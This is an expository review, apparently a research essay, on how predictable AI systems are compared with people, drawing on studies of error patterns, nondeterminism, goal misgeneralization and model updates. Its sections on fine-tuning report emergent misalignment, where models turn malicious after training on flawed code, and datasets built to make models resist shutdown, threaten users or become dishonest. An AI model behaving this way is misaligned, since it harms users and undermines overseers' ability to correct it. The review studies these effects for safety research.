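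This concerns how well people feel they understand, rather than how accurately they predict. It is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people say that machines are harder to understand, but it can't explain the gap in Kandul and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, where the students' accuracy differed but their confidence did not.

### Do newer models fail where people fail?

Projecting human difficulty onto a machine misleads only where the machine struggles with different problems than people do. ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and if newer models struggled with the same problems as people, projection would be a decent way to predict where the models fail.

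Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 models from three families on sums, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They estimated human difficulty from features such as the number of digits to carry in a sum, and checked these estimates against people's expectations. For almost every model and task, success fell as difficulty rose. One likely reason this differs from Dreyfuss and Raux's flat result is that these tasks covered a wider range of difficulty, up to 100-digit sums and 20-letter anagrams, far beyond school problems.

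Even so, almost no level of difficulty was low enough for users to stop checking the answers. No model in Meta's LLaMA family reached 60% correct at the easiest level of any task, after correcting for lucky guesses. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard problems, though it was almost perfect on easy science questions. Versions trained to follow instructions were right more often than the raw versions, but their errors matched human difficulty less closely. Human difficulty was therefore a rough guide to a model's error boundary, the line between the inputs it handles correctly and those it gets wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar lapses in newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the collection can't be used to estimate how common such lapses are.

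The best recent data come from *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026), which tested models on 339 mathematics problems from South Korea's college entrance exam. The published error rates for these problems cover hundreds of thousands of examinees. With reasoning switched on, so that the model works through a problem before answering, GPT-5.1 got 93% right, Claude Opus 4.5 got 88%, and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro got 99%.

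With reasoning, the models' error rates seemed to rise less steeply as problems got harder for humans. For each extra percentage point of human error, GPT-5.1's error rate rose by 0.74 points without reasoning and 0.14 with it. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 0.81 and 0.32. These slopes warrant some caution, because the published regression lines don't fit the published scores. GPT-5.1's line puts its error rate below 5% even on the hardest problems, but the model got 7% of all problems wrong.

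A shallower slope also results partly from arithmetic, because a model that rarely fails has few errors to distribute. The error rates for all the tested models, taken together, show this more clearly.

| Problems, by share of examinees who failed | Models' error rate without reasoning | Models' error rate with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50% | 54% | 17% |
| 51% to 75% | 68% | 30% |
| Over 75% | 75% | 41% |

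Without reasoning, the models failed the group of problems that people find hardest about 1.4 times as often as the easiest group. With reasoning, the ratio rose to about 2.4, so the remaining errors were relatively more concentrated on the problems that people find hard. But human difficulty explained only 18% of the variation between problems in the models' average accuracy with reasoning, down from 27% without it. An observer who used human difficulty to forecast errors would do better than chance but still miss many of them.

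Some of the errors would look bizarre to a person. On one problem that 38% of examinees failed, the open model GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly when it replied briefly. With reasoning switched on, it produced thousands of tokens (word fragments) of working and got the answer wrong in all five attempts. Park and colleagues counted such reversals in three model families and found them on between 2% and 5% of the easier problems.

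The pattern can also change between releases. For each model, Park and colleagues calculated the share of problems on which it did worse than the examinees. Reasoning cut this share by 24 percentage points more on hard problems than on easy ones in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by 4 points more on easy problems in the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. So a user who has learned where one version tends to fail may have to relearn this for the next, even if the two have similar scores.

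Other tasks also show a moderate match between what people and models find difficult. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models with 10,000 human solvers of each *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzle. The rank correlation between human difficulty and the models' misses was between 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 means an identical order. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) used deliberately confusing computer code. Four small reasoning models had correlations with human accuracy of 0.30 to 0.47, while models trained for coding or for following instructions were near zero. Observers made no forecasts in any of these studies, but the results suggest that projecting from human difficulty could work somewhat for some models.

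Chatbots are not very good at estimating which problems people will find hard. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's estimates of difficulty had a correlation of only 0.34 with students' real difficulty, below the 0.44 of the older GPT-4.1. The models' estimates were closer to one another than to the students' real difficulty.

People still seem to project human ideas of difficulty onto newer systems, though this may not affect what they do. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw an AI tool make errors on either easy or hard tasks, then bid for the right to use it. The difficulty of the failed tasks changed how well they expected the tool to perform, but not how much they bid. In an exploratory analysis, the effect on expectations appeared mainly among people who rarely read or watch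 anything about AI. If that result replicates, following news about AI may weaken projection, though using chatbots made no difference in He and colleagues' experiment.

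## Does randomness make a machine harder to anticipate?

Randomness limits forecasts of people and machines in the same way, so on its own it lowers forecasting scores for both without widening the gap between them. The gap would grow if machines behaved more randomly than people, or if observers coped worse with randomness in machines. No published experiment seems to have varied the randomness of both people and machines for the same observers, so nearly all the evidence below concerns machines alone.

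### Why a machine may act differently the second time

Behavior can differ between two occasions that look identical to an observer. The simplest reason is chance in the environment, such as a website loading slowly. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents two minutes per question and counted a timeout as a wrong answer, so a delay caused by a slow website can be recorded as an agent's error. The same website would also delay a person doing the task.

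Many machines also choose partly at random by design. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely one, which makes the model more repeatable but can also make it worse at its tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31% of its tasks at temperature 1 and only 20% at temperature 0, with the same simple software for running commands in both cases.

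A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, because computers round numbers, and the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many users' requests it is processing together. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

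*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which the open model Qwen3-235B responded to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and gave 80 different answers. All the answers matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the researchers changed the model's computation so that the order in which it added numbers no longer depended on how many requests were processed together, all 1,000 answers were identical.

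Rounding can affect results as well as wording. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the same models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and number of simultaneous requests. On a competition mathematics test, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. The variation disappeared when the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

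A machine may also follow a fixed rule that uses information the observer cannot see. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, came across an example while comparing a model's answers on different chips. The template for Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, inserts the date into the model's instructions. When a set of tests ran past midnight, the date in the instructions changed, and the share of prompts with different answers on different chips rose by up to 37.6 percentage points. The increase looked like a hardware fault, but the new date had caused it.

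Hidden information is the clearest case of randomness that exists only for a particular observer, but there are others. Server load is random to a user, but the company that runs the server has records of it. Deliberate sampling usually relies on pseudorandom numbers, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets users set the starting value for each request, so that the model repeats its answer exactly even at temperatures above 0. This helps an engineer replay a failure but doesn't help anyone foresee it the first time.

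### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose that in some situation an agent takes action a with probability p_a, and that its likeliest action has probability p. An observer forecasts action a with probability q_a and has no information about how the chance will fall. The observer's expected accuracy is then

Σ q_a p_a ≤ p

because a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term. The observer reaches the ceiling by always forecasting the likeliest action. With an agent that turns left 70% of the time, always forecasting "left" scores 70%. An observer who tries to match the agent's habits, forecasting "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30%, scores only 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

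Despite this ceiling, the observer can be perfectly calibrated by giving "left" a 70% chance every time. The ceiling depends on what is being forecast. In the Feynman test, the most common complete answer appeared 78 times in 1,000, so nobody could correctly forecast the exact text more than 7.8% of the time. But a forecast that the answer would place Feynman's birth in New York would have been right every time.

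An agent's randomness is easy to confuse with an observer's poor understanding of the agent. For example, two warehouse robots might reach the same fork many times a day. Robot A turns left 80% of the time, at random, and the observer knows this. Robot B never acts at random. It turns left if its battery is more than half full and right otherwise, but the observer believes that it picks the less crowded aisle. The observer is 90% sure of each forecast for Robot B, but only 60% of them are right.

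| | Robot A: random but understood | Robot B: fixed rule, misunderstood |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Observer's accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Observer's Brier score (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.33 |

The observer does worse on Robot B, which has no randomness, and would have had a better Brier score (0.25) by predicting 50% every time. But an observer who noticed the battery light could predict Robot B perfectly, whereas the observer of Robot A has nothing left to learn and will still be wrong on one trip in five.

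### Learning when Marvin is wrong

Randomness can also make it harder to learn whatever pattern there is. The main experiment on this, in *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), used an online game set on an assembly line. In each round the player sees an object with features such as color, size and shape, and an AI called Marvin recommends whether to label it defective. The player can accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button, which gives the right answer but earns nothing. Accepting earns 4 cents if Marvin is right and costs 16 cents if Marvin is wrong.

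The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so players couldn't learn to spot defects themselves. They could make money only by learning Marvin's error boundary. If Marvin has a chance r of being right about an object, accepting is worth on average

4r − 16(1 − r) = 20r − 16 cents

which is zero when r is 0.8. A player should therefore accept only if Marvin seems more than 80% reliable for that kind of object. This makes the game an indirect test of forecasting. A player who thinks Marvin is 75% likely to be right should still press "compute".

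Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers per condition on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. To remove spam, they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter. This probably also removed some honest workers who never figured Marvin out, so the results may make learning look easier than it was.

Players generally improved during the game. The paper describes one worker whose Marvin always failed on small circles. After some losses, the worker learned to override Marvin on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. The worker learned to override those too, made another mistake on a small red circle, and after that handled small circles of every color correctly.

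Players scored higher when Marvin's errors followed a simple pattern, such as "red squares", than when they followed a compound one, such as "red squares or small circles". They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because there were more patterns to consider. But for a given number of features, adding a condition to a pattern improved scores. For example, "small red squares" covers fewer objects than "red squares", so the errors are more specific.

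In those conditions, Marvin failed on every object that fit the pattern and on no others. The researchers then made the errors partly random. The table shows Marvin's error rates in the four conditions they compared and the average value of accepting, calculated from the payoffs.

| Condition | Errors on objects that fit the pattern | Errors on other objects | Value of accepting, pattern / other (cents) |
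|---|---|---|---|
| No randomness | 100% | 0% | −16 / +4 |
| Some randomness, one side | 85% | 0% | −13 / +4 |
| More randomness, one side | 70% | 0% | −10 / +4 |
| Randomness on both sides | 85% | 15% | −13 / +1 |

When Marvin never failed outside the pattern, the share of workers who made the best choice rose toward 100% over the game. When it could fail on any object, the share stayed close to 50%. Randomness only within the pattern also did some harm. In the 70% condition, there were noticeably more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half the workers trusted it. Some of this distrust was sensible, since Marvin was right on 30% of the objects in the pattern only by luck, and accepting its answers on them was still a bad bet.

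The two-sided result is striking because the best possible score had barely changed. A player who knew the pattern could have predicted Marvin's errors with 85% accuracy. Randomness seems to have impaired learning far more than it lowered that score.

The payoffs could also explain this result. Outside the pattern, Marvin was right 85% of the time, just above the break-even point of 80%, so accepting was worth one cent a round instead of four. Even a worker who knew the pattern would have needed to see about 200 objects outside it to be reasonably sure that Marvin was above break-even. Some workers may therefore have understood Marvin fairly well and still declined a bet that was hardly worth taking. Asking workers to predict each error directly would have settled whether this happened.

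Nobody in the game had to predict a person, so the study doesn't show whether a human colleague who made the same random mistakes would have been easier to learn. There has been little research on this since. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper published in July 2026, describes little prior work comparing different patterns of AI error. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* recommends new experiments that vary how easily people can learn such patterns.

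### How much do current agents vary?

Bjarnason and colleagues measured variation on 500 programming tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real software project. They tested all 12 combinations of three models, two sets of supporting software and two temperature settings, running each combination ten times on each task, for 60,000 attempts in all.

The overall scores were fairly stable, with the best and worst runs of each combination differing by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Results on individual tasks were much less predictable. With one set of supporting software, DeepSWE-preview solved 34% of tasks on an average run. Given five attempts at each task, it would solve 53% at least once but only 16% every time. So on more than a third of the tasks, it would succeed on some attempts and fail on others. For Devstral-2, a stronger model, the share was about a quarter.

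Setting the temperature to 0 made two attempts diverge later, but it didn't make the scores more stable. In one pair of attempts at temperature 0, a model reasoned identically for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one attempt and "Let me check" in the other. In the first attempt, it searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the problem.

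A different set of measurements allows an estimate of the ceiling for newer agents. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, and Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes their results. They measure each task's outcome consistency as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. This measure is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 for an even split. Two of the tracker's pages, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, give figures for simulated airline customer service.

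If an agent's true chance of success on a task is p, the best forecast of success or failure is right with probability ½(1 + |2p − 1|). If C is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, the average of |2p − 1| lies between C and √C, so the ceiling on average forecast accuracy lies between ½(1 + C) and ½(1 + √C). An agent looks more consistent over five runs than it is, because five runs can't split evenly and chance can make the split lopsided. A fair coin would score 0.2 on average, and in general the expected score is 0.2 + 0.8C. The ceilings below correct for this. They are calculated from the published scores and are not Princeton's own figures.

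| Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome | Ceiling for any forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least consistent of 15, all tasks | 50.3% | 0.55 | 50% | 72–83% |
| Most consistent of 15, all tasks | 79.0% | 0.87 | 79% | 92–96% |
| GPT-5.5, airline tasks | 79.5% | 0.83 | 80% | 89–94% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, airline tasks | 20.5% | 0.76 | 80% | 85–92% |

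To reach these ceilings, an observer would need to know the agent's chance of success on every task, which no ordinary user does. The ceilings are still well above what constant guessing achieves, so a skilled observer could improve on constant guessing. Claude 3 Haiku, a weak model from 2024, fails about as often as GPT-5.5 succeeds, and its ceiling is only slightly lower than GPT-5.5's.

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order, so the exact sequence can be predicted less accurately, at best, than which tools the agent will use. They also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

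A model can be less consistent by some measures and still be easier to forecast. Mustahsan and colleagues ran each question up to 64 times and calculated how much of the variation in results came from differences between questions and how much from differences between runs. On the hardest questions in the GAIA set, differences between runs accounted for about 70% of the variation for GPT-4o, compared with 37% for GPT-5. But GPT-4o got only 6.6% of those questions right, so an observer who always forecast failure would have been right 93% of the time. GPT-5 got 44.2% right. From these figures, the best possible Brier score, where lower is better, is about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5.

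### Lower scores or a wider gap?

In gambling experiments, people too are often inconsistent when they face the same pair of bets twice. Suppose someone switches on a quarter of these repeats, which is within the range found in such experiments. If the two choices are independent and the person picks their preferred bet with the same probability p each time, then 2p(1 − p) = 0.25, so p is about 0.85. Nobody could then forecast that person's choices with more than about 85% accuracy.

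By the same reasoning, a task's result would change between two runs about 8% of the time for the most consistent agent in Princeton's data and 28% for the least consistent. Choosing a bet is very different from rebooking a flight, so this comparison shows only that human inconsistency can be similar in size. A fair comparison would be hard because a researcher can restart an AI agent from the same point, but a person remembers the first attempt. People also vary on purpose, for example by trying new moves in a long game.

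Adding the same amount of randomness to two agents should shrink the gap in how accurately observers forecast them. Suppose a coin toss replaces each agent's result with probability ε, and observers keep making the same forecasts. A forecast accuracy of a then becomes (1 − ε)a + ε/2. Since ε/2 is the same for both agents, the gap is multiplied by 1 − ε. In Kandul and colleagues' spacecraft experiment, students who knew who was flying forecast the human's landings 9.6 percentage points more accurately than the AI's. If coin tosses had decided a fifth of all the landings, the gap would have been 7.7 points.

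That calculation assumes that observers respond to randomness in people and machines in the same way, and they may not. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalized more broadly from an AI's error than from a comparable human error, apparently because they saw AI as inflexible and unable to learn from its mistakes. An observer should conclude very little from a fluke. Someone who takes a machine's fluke as a sign of a general weakness, but dismisses a person's, will predict the machine less accurately even if both are equally random. The experiments measured people's impressions, however, not the accuracy of their forecasts.

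## What happens when the situation is new?

A deterministic agent can still surprise people who have watched it for years. Its past behavior usually fits several policies that produce the same actions in every situation so far but different actions in the next one. It is difficult to say whether this makes machines harder to anticipate than people, because the evidence is mostly a theorem that covers both and experiments on machines alone.

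*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that learned to play Procgen, a set of video games that keep generating new levels so that players can't memorize them. In one game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. Throughout training, an agent trying to get the coin would have behaved the same as one trying to run to the right, so nobody watching could have told which goal it had learned.

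Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts this with capability misgeneralization, in which the agent becomes incompetent when the situation changes. A supervisor can often see incompetence, but an agent with the wrong goal still clears every obstacle and looks as skillful as before. Better planning may make matters worse, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more effectively.

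More varied training levels reduced the problem in Procgen. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that agents in simple grid worlds could still learn the wrong goal from randomly varied levels. Concentrating training on the levels where the agent fell furthest short of the best possible score worked better, though not perfectly.

### What an observer can rule out

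*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how well an observer can use past behavior to predict an agent that has a world model, an internal account of what causes what. The agent uses the model to work out the likely result of each option and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results, but not the model.

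The main assumption is grounding:

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d

Here V stands for all the variables in the situation, P_d for their real probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for their probabilities in the agent's model. In words, the agent has correct expectations about what follows its decisions in the setting where the observer watched it. This is plausible for an agent that trained there, and the agent can still be wrong about other settings.

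Bellot and colleagues call the agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision, no matter which of the possible world models the agent has, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Even weak predictability is valuable if the observer can rule out the dangerous decision.

Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called the tablet and the injection. Patients fall into five equally common types, and neither the AI nor the observer can see which type a patient is. Two of the types naturally have good blood pressure. The AI must now treat patients who also take a second drug, which gives all of them good blood pressure. The table shows whether each treatment works (✓) or fails (✗) for each type, with the tablet first and the injection second. The last two columns come from two world models the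 AI might have.

| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Without the second drug | With it, under model A | With it, under model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | ✗ / ✓ | ✗ / ✓ | ✗ / ✓ |
| 2 | Poor | ✗ / ✓ | ✗ / ✗ | ✓ / ✗ |
| 3 | Poor | ✓ / ✗ | ✗ / ✓ | ✓ / ✗ |
| 4 | Good | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / ✓ | ✓ / ✓ |
| 5 | Poor | ✗ / ✗ | ✗ / ✓ | ✓ / ✗ |
| Success rate | | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

When everyone has good blood pressure, the AI's choice depends on which model it uses. With model A, it expects success rates of 0.2 for the tablet and 0.8 for the injection, so it will choose the injection. With model B, it expects 0.8 and 0.4, so it will choose the tablet. A forecaster could easily miss the second possibility, because without the second drug the injection does better overall and works for every patient with good blood pressure. Watching more patients wouldn't help, since both models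 fit the existing record exactly. They differ only in their predictions for types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever seen with good blood pressure.

Theorem 1 gives the exact condition for ruling a decision out. Let z be the value that the change imposes (here, good blood pressure), c whatever the agent knows about the case, and Y the utility, on a scale from 0 to 1. For a decision d, let p be the probability of z in the record, q the probability of z and c together, and m the average of Y when both occur. Primes mark the same quantities for another decision, d*. The agent is weakly predictable if and only if there are two such decisions for which

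mq / (q + 1 − p) − (m′q′ + 1 − p′) / (q′ + 1 − p′) > 0

The first fraction is the worst result the agent could expect from d in the new situation, given the record. The second is the best result it could expect from d*. If the worst case for d is better than the best case for d*, the agent will not choose d*.

When the agent knows nothing about the individual case, q equals p, so both denominators equal 1 and the condition becomes

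mp − (m′p′ + 1 − p′) > 0

The injection worked for the 40% of patients who have naturally good blood pressure. In the worst case, it fails for everyone else and its success rate is 0.4. The tablet worked for half of that 40%. In the best case, it also works for the other 60% and its success rate is 0.8. The difference is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so the observer can't rule out the tablet. The observer can't rule out the injection either, because the same calculation gives 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8.

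The result depends heavily on how often the imposed value occurred before. Suppose that 90% of patients had naturally good blood pressure, with the same success rates among them. The injection's worst case would then be 0.9 and the tablet's best case 0.55, so an observer could be certain that the AI would choose the injection. With these success rates, the observer can be certain whenever more than two-thirds of patients have good blood pressure. So an observer can sometimes predict behavior in a new situation confidently, as long as the situation is mostly made of familiar parts.

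Bellot and colleagues also show that watching the agent in several settings narrows the range of possible models. But if the agent learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, and not how, an observer can't rule anything out. Uncertainty about the agent's goal also makes prediction harder. In one version of the example, the AI pursues its own measure of health, which is at least 90% likely to register a success when the intended measure does. The difference for ruling out the tablet then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer has no idea how the two measures are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, which makes the record useless.

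### Does the limit apply to people too?

Bellot and colleagues write about AI, but their theorem covers any agent, human or machine, that acts on a world model, has correct expectations in the familiar setting and chooses what it thinks best. People and real AI systems both meet these conditions only roughly, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one to be more predictable than the other.

If people are still easier to anticipate in new situations, the advantage must come from something other than the record of their behavior. It most likely comes from what observers already know about people, who have similar bodies and upbringings and share many goals. An observer watching a person play the coin game would assume that the player wanted the coin. In the medical example, an observer who knew that a doctor had trained from ordinary textbooks might dismiss model B, because in that model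 the injection does worse once every patient has good blood pressure. This explanation is an inference from the theorem, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) supports the general idea with a philosophical argument rather than an experiment. It claims that people anticipate one another by knowing an agent's history and what type of agent it is, because agents of the same type develop in similar ways.

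The guessing game from He and colleagues is better evidence. Few participants would have had much practice at it, but they could forecast other people's average guess well by assuming others would play roughly as they did. The same assumption, an instance of human projection, misled them about GPT-4o.

Other evidence is less favorable to the inference. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes forecasts of a randomized trial in which people attempted laboratory biology tasks with or without help from language models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the participants who had only the internet to succeed at three core tasks, and 7% did. Knowing about people didn't make the forecasts accurate, even when the forecasters were biologists. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, did better than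 the experts in virology and biosecurity.

The forecasters made a larger error on the contribution of language models, predicting 27% when the actual figure was 5%. This fits the inference only loosely, because it concerns people using a machine rather than a machine acting alone. A machine's unusual training also doesn't always make its behavior hard to predict, since people can often guess how a classifier will label an image made to fool it.

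### Forecasting what fine-tuning will do

Fine-tuning trains a finished language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a skill. The developer then has to anticipate how the model will respond to everything the dataset doesn't cover. Researchers made such forecasts in several studies, but none of these studies collected matching forecasts about people, so the results can't be used to compare how predictable models and people are.

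The best-known surprise came in early 2025, when Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 examples of a user asking for code and an assistant supplying it with unmentioned security flaws. The models went on to praise Nazis and suggest electrocution as a cure for boredom, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). GPT-4o gave clearly malicious answers to 20% of a selected group of questions and 5.9% of a larger one, which it almost never did without the fine-tuning. The team called this emergent misalignment.

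Before publishing, the team gave researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible findings that included the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in *on emergent misalignment*, an essay about the reaction to the work, reports that these researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. Once the results were public, many people claimed to have expected them. A survey taken beforehand is much better evidence than such claims, although a rating of surprise is a cruder measure than a probability.

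*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* offers an explanation similar to the coin problem. A model could fit a narrowly harmful dataset by learning to do harm only in that area or in general. The general solution turns out to be more stable and efficient for the model, but this is hard to tell from reading the data.

The surveyed researchers' expectations were defensible, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. A forecast that the effect would not appear would have been right for most of them. The effect can also depend on details that readers would think unimportant. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), differences in answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once.

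The most informative test of researchers' forecasts so far is by Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They used an automated search to build thousands of small datasets that look ordinary but change a model's behavior in some unrelated way. One consists of everyday questions and answers, yet a model fine-tuned on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

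Ye and colleagues showed a selection of 64 datasets to 25 machine-learning researchers. For each dataset, the researchers chose which of eight behaviors it would cause, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or writing as if from the nineteenth century. Four participants failed an attention check, and the other 21 made 168 forecasts, of which 63% were right. Random guesses would have been right half the time, since most datasets caused more than one behavior.

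Even that result may overstate how well the researchers predicted the model's behavior. Two-thirds of the datasets made the model more likely to resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored about 67%, though the researchers could not have known this base rate. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right 86% of the time, partly because it often gave the same answer. If only the behavior that each dataset was built to cause counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, where chance is 12.5%.

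These figures can't be applied to ordinary training data, because the search favored datasets whose effects were hard to predict. The researchers beat chance by 24 percentage points on the datasets that AI auditors found easiest, but by only 5 on the hardest. The effects were also often small, and some disappeared when Ye and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning. But the problem does occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, an effect that was discovered only after the model's release.

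*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI systems could predict whether a given dataset would noticeably increase a given failure, such as sycophancy or deception, in a given model. It posed over 5,000 of these questions and scored the forecasters by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the failure increased than to one where it didn't. Frontier models that answered directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where guessing scores 0.5.

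A more structured forecaster reached 0.80. It has one AI model search the whole dataset for corrupting patterns and another rate how coherently and how broadly those patterns push toward misbehavior. A simple statistical formula then combines the two ratings with how often the failure occurred in other cases and how often the model misbehaved before fine-tuning. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.785 when given the same four numbers, though its stated probabilities were less accurate. So the data contained useful clues that the models missed when they read a sample of it and answered directly.

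An observer with access to the model's internals can predict still more. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close each test question was to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. Closer questions tended to get more malicious answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation between distance and malice of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how its answers would vary afterwards.

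Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is predictable. Their method predicts which questions will elicit it, but they already knew the datasets caused it. The researchers in the 2025 survey had to predict that it would happen at all, which is harder.

Low scores on such questions might also have little to do with machines being strange, since AI researchers find it hard to forecast many kinds of experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes* (2025), 25 experts judged which of two research ideas would perform better. On ideas about language processing, they were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance, while a fine-tuned AI system was right 64.4% of the time.

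### When the machine itself changes

A software update can change the agent while the situation stays the same. For observers, this is similar to facing a new situation, because their past experience is with a policy that no longer exists.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, showed that an update can make an AI more accurate and still make the team of person and AI perform worse. Partway through the assembly-line game, they replaced its AI, Marvin, with a more accurate version. When the new version made mistakes where the old one had been reliable, players who had learned where the old one failed trusted the new one at the wrong moments, and the team performed worse.

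Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. An invented example with the game's payoffs shows why compatibility matters. A player gains 4 cents for accepting a right answer and loses 16 for accepting a wrong one. Of 100 objects, 20 are red squares, and the player has learned to override the old Marvin on those and accept its answer on the rest.

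| Version | Correct answers out of 100 | Where it fails | Compatibility | Earnings if the player's habits don't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old Marvin | 80 | All 20 red squares | | $3.20 |
| Compatible update | 90 | 10 of the red squares | 100% | $3.20 |
| Incompatible update | 90 | 10 other objects | 87.5% | $1.20 |

Both updates make Marvin equally accurate. But the incompatible one costs the player most of their earnings, because the player accepts ten wrong answers and keeps overriding Marvin on red squares, where it no longer fails. A player who worked out the new pattern could earn $3.60, but would first have to lose money to discover the change.

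Bansal and colleagues found that standard training methods did not produce compatible updates on three high-stakes classification tasks. These methods are designed to reduce total errors, without giving extra weight to new ones. The researchers propose adding a penalty during retraining for mistakes on cases that the old version handled correctly. Developers can adjust the penalty depending on how much accuracy they are willing to give up for compatibility.

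The experiment did not include a human partner whose skills changed in the same way. People also change with training and age, but it would be odd for a colleague to return from a course better on average and suddenly unreliable at something easy. When a new person takes over a job, everybody can see that it is someone else, but an online service can switch models without changing the name on the screen.

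## Does it matter how finely behavior is divided into actions?

How finely behavior is divided into actions has a large effect on how well observers predict it. The same observer, watching the same machine, can score almost perfectly or very poorly depending on whether the forecast is of the next control input, the next maneuver or the final goal. It is much less clear whether finer divisions widen the gap in predictability between machines and people, because the main experiments on forecasting actions tested only machines.

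### How the unit changes the score

Suppose a driving program sets the steering angle 20 times a second and repeats its last setting 95% of the time. An observer who always predicts "the same again" is right 95% of the time but never foresees a turn. The table shows how well this observer would do over longer intervals if each setting had an independent 5% chance of differing from the last.

| Length of the interval | Score for always saying "no change" | Score for always saying "some change" |
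|---|---|---|
| 1 frame (0.05 seconds) | 95% | 5% |
| 10 frames (0.5 seconds) | 60% | 40% |
| 20 frames (1 second) | 36% | 64% |
| 60 frames (3 seconds) | 5% | 95% |

With three-second intervals, the observer can get back to 95% by giving the opposite answer, but still doesn't know where the car is going.

A fairer score measures the improvement over a simple baseline:

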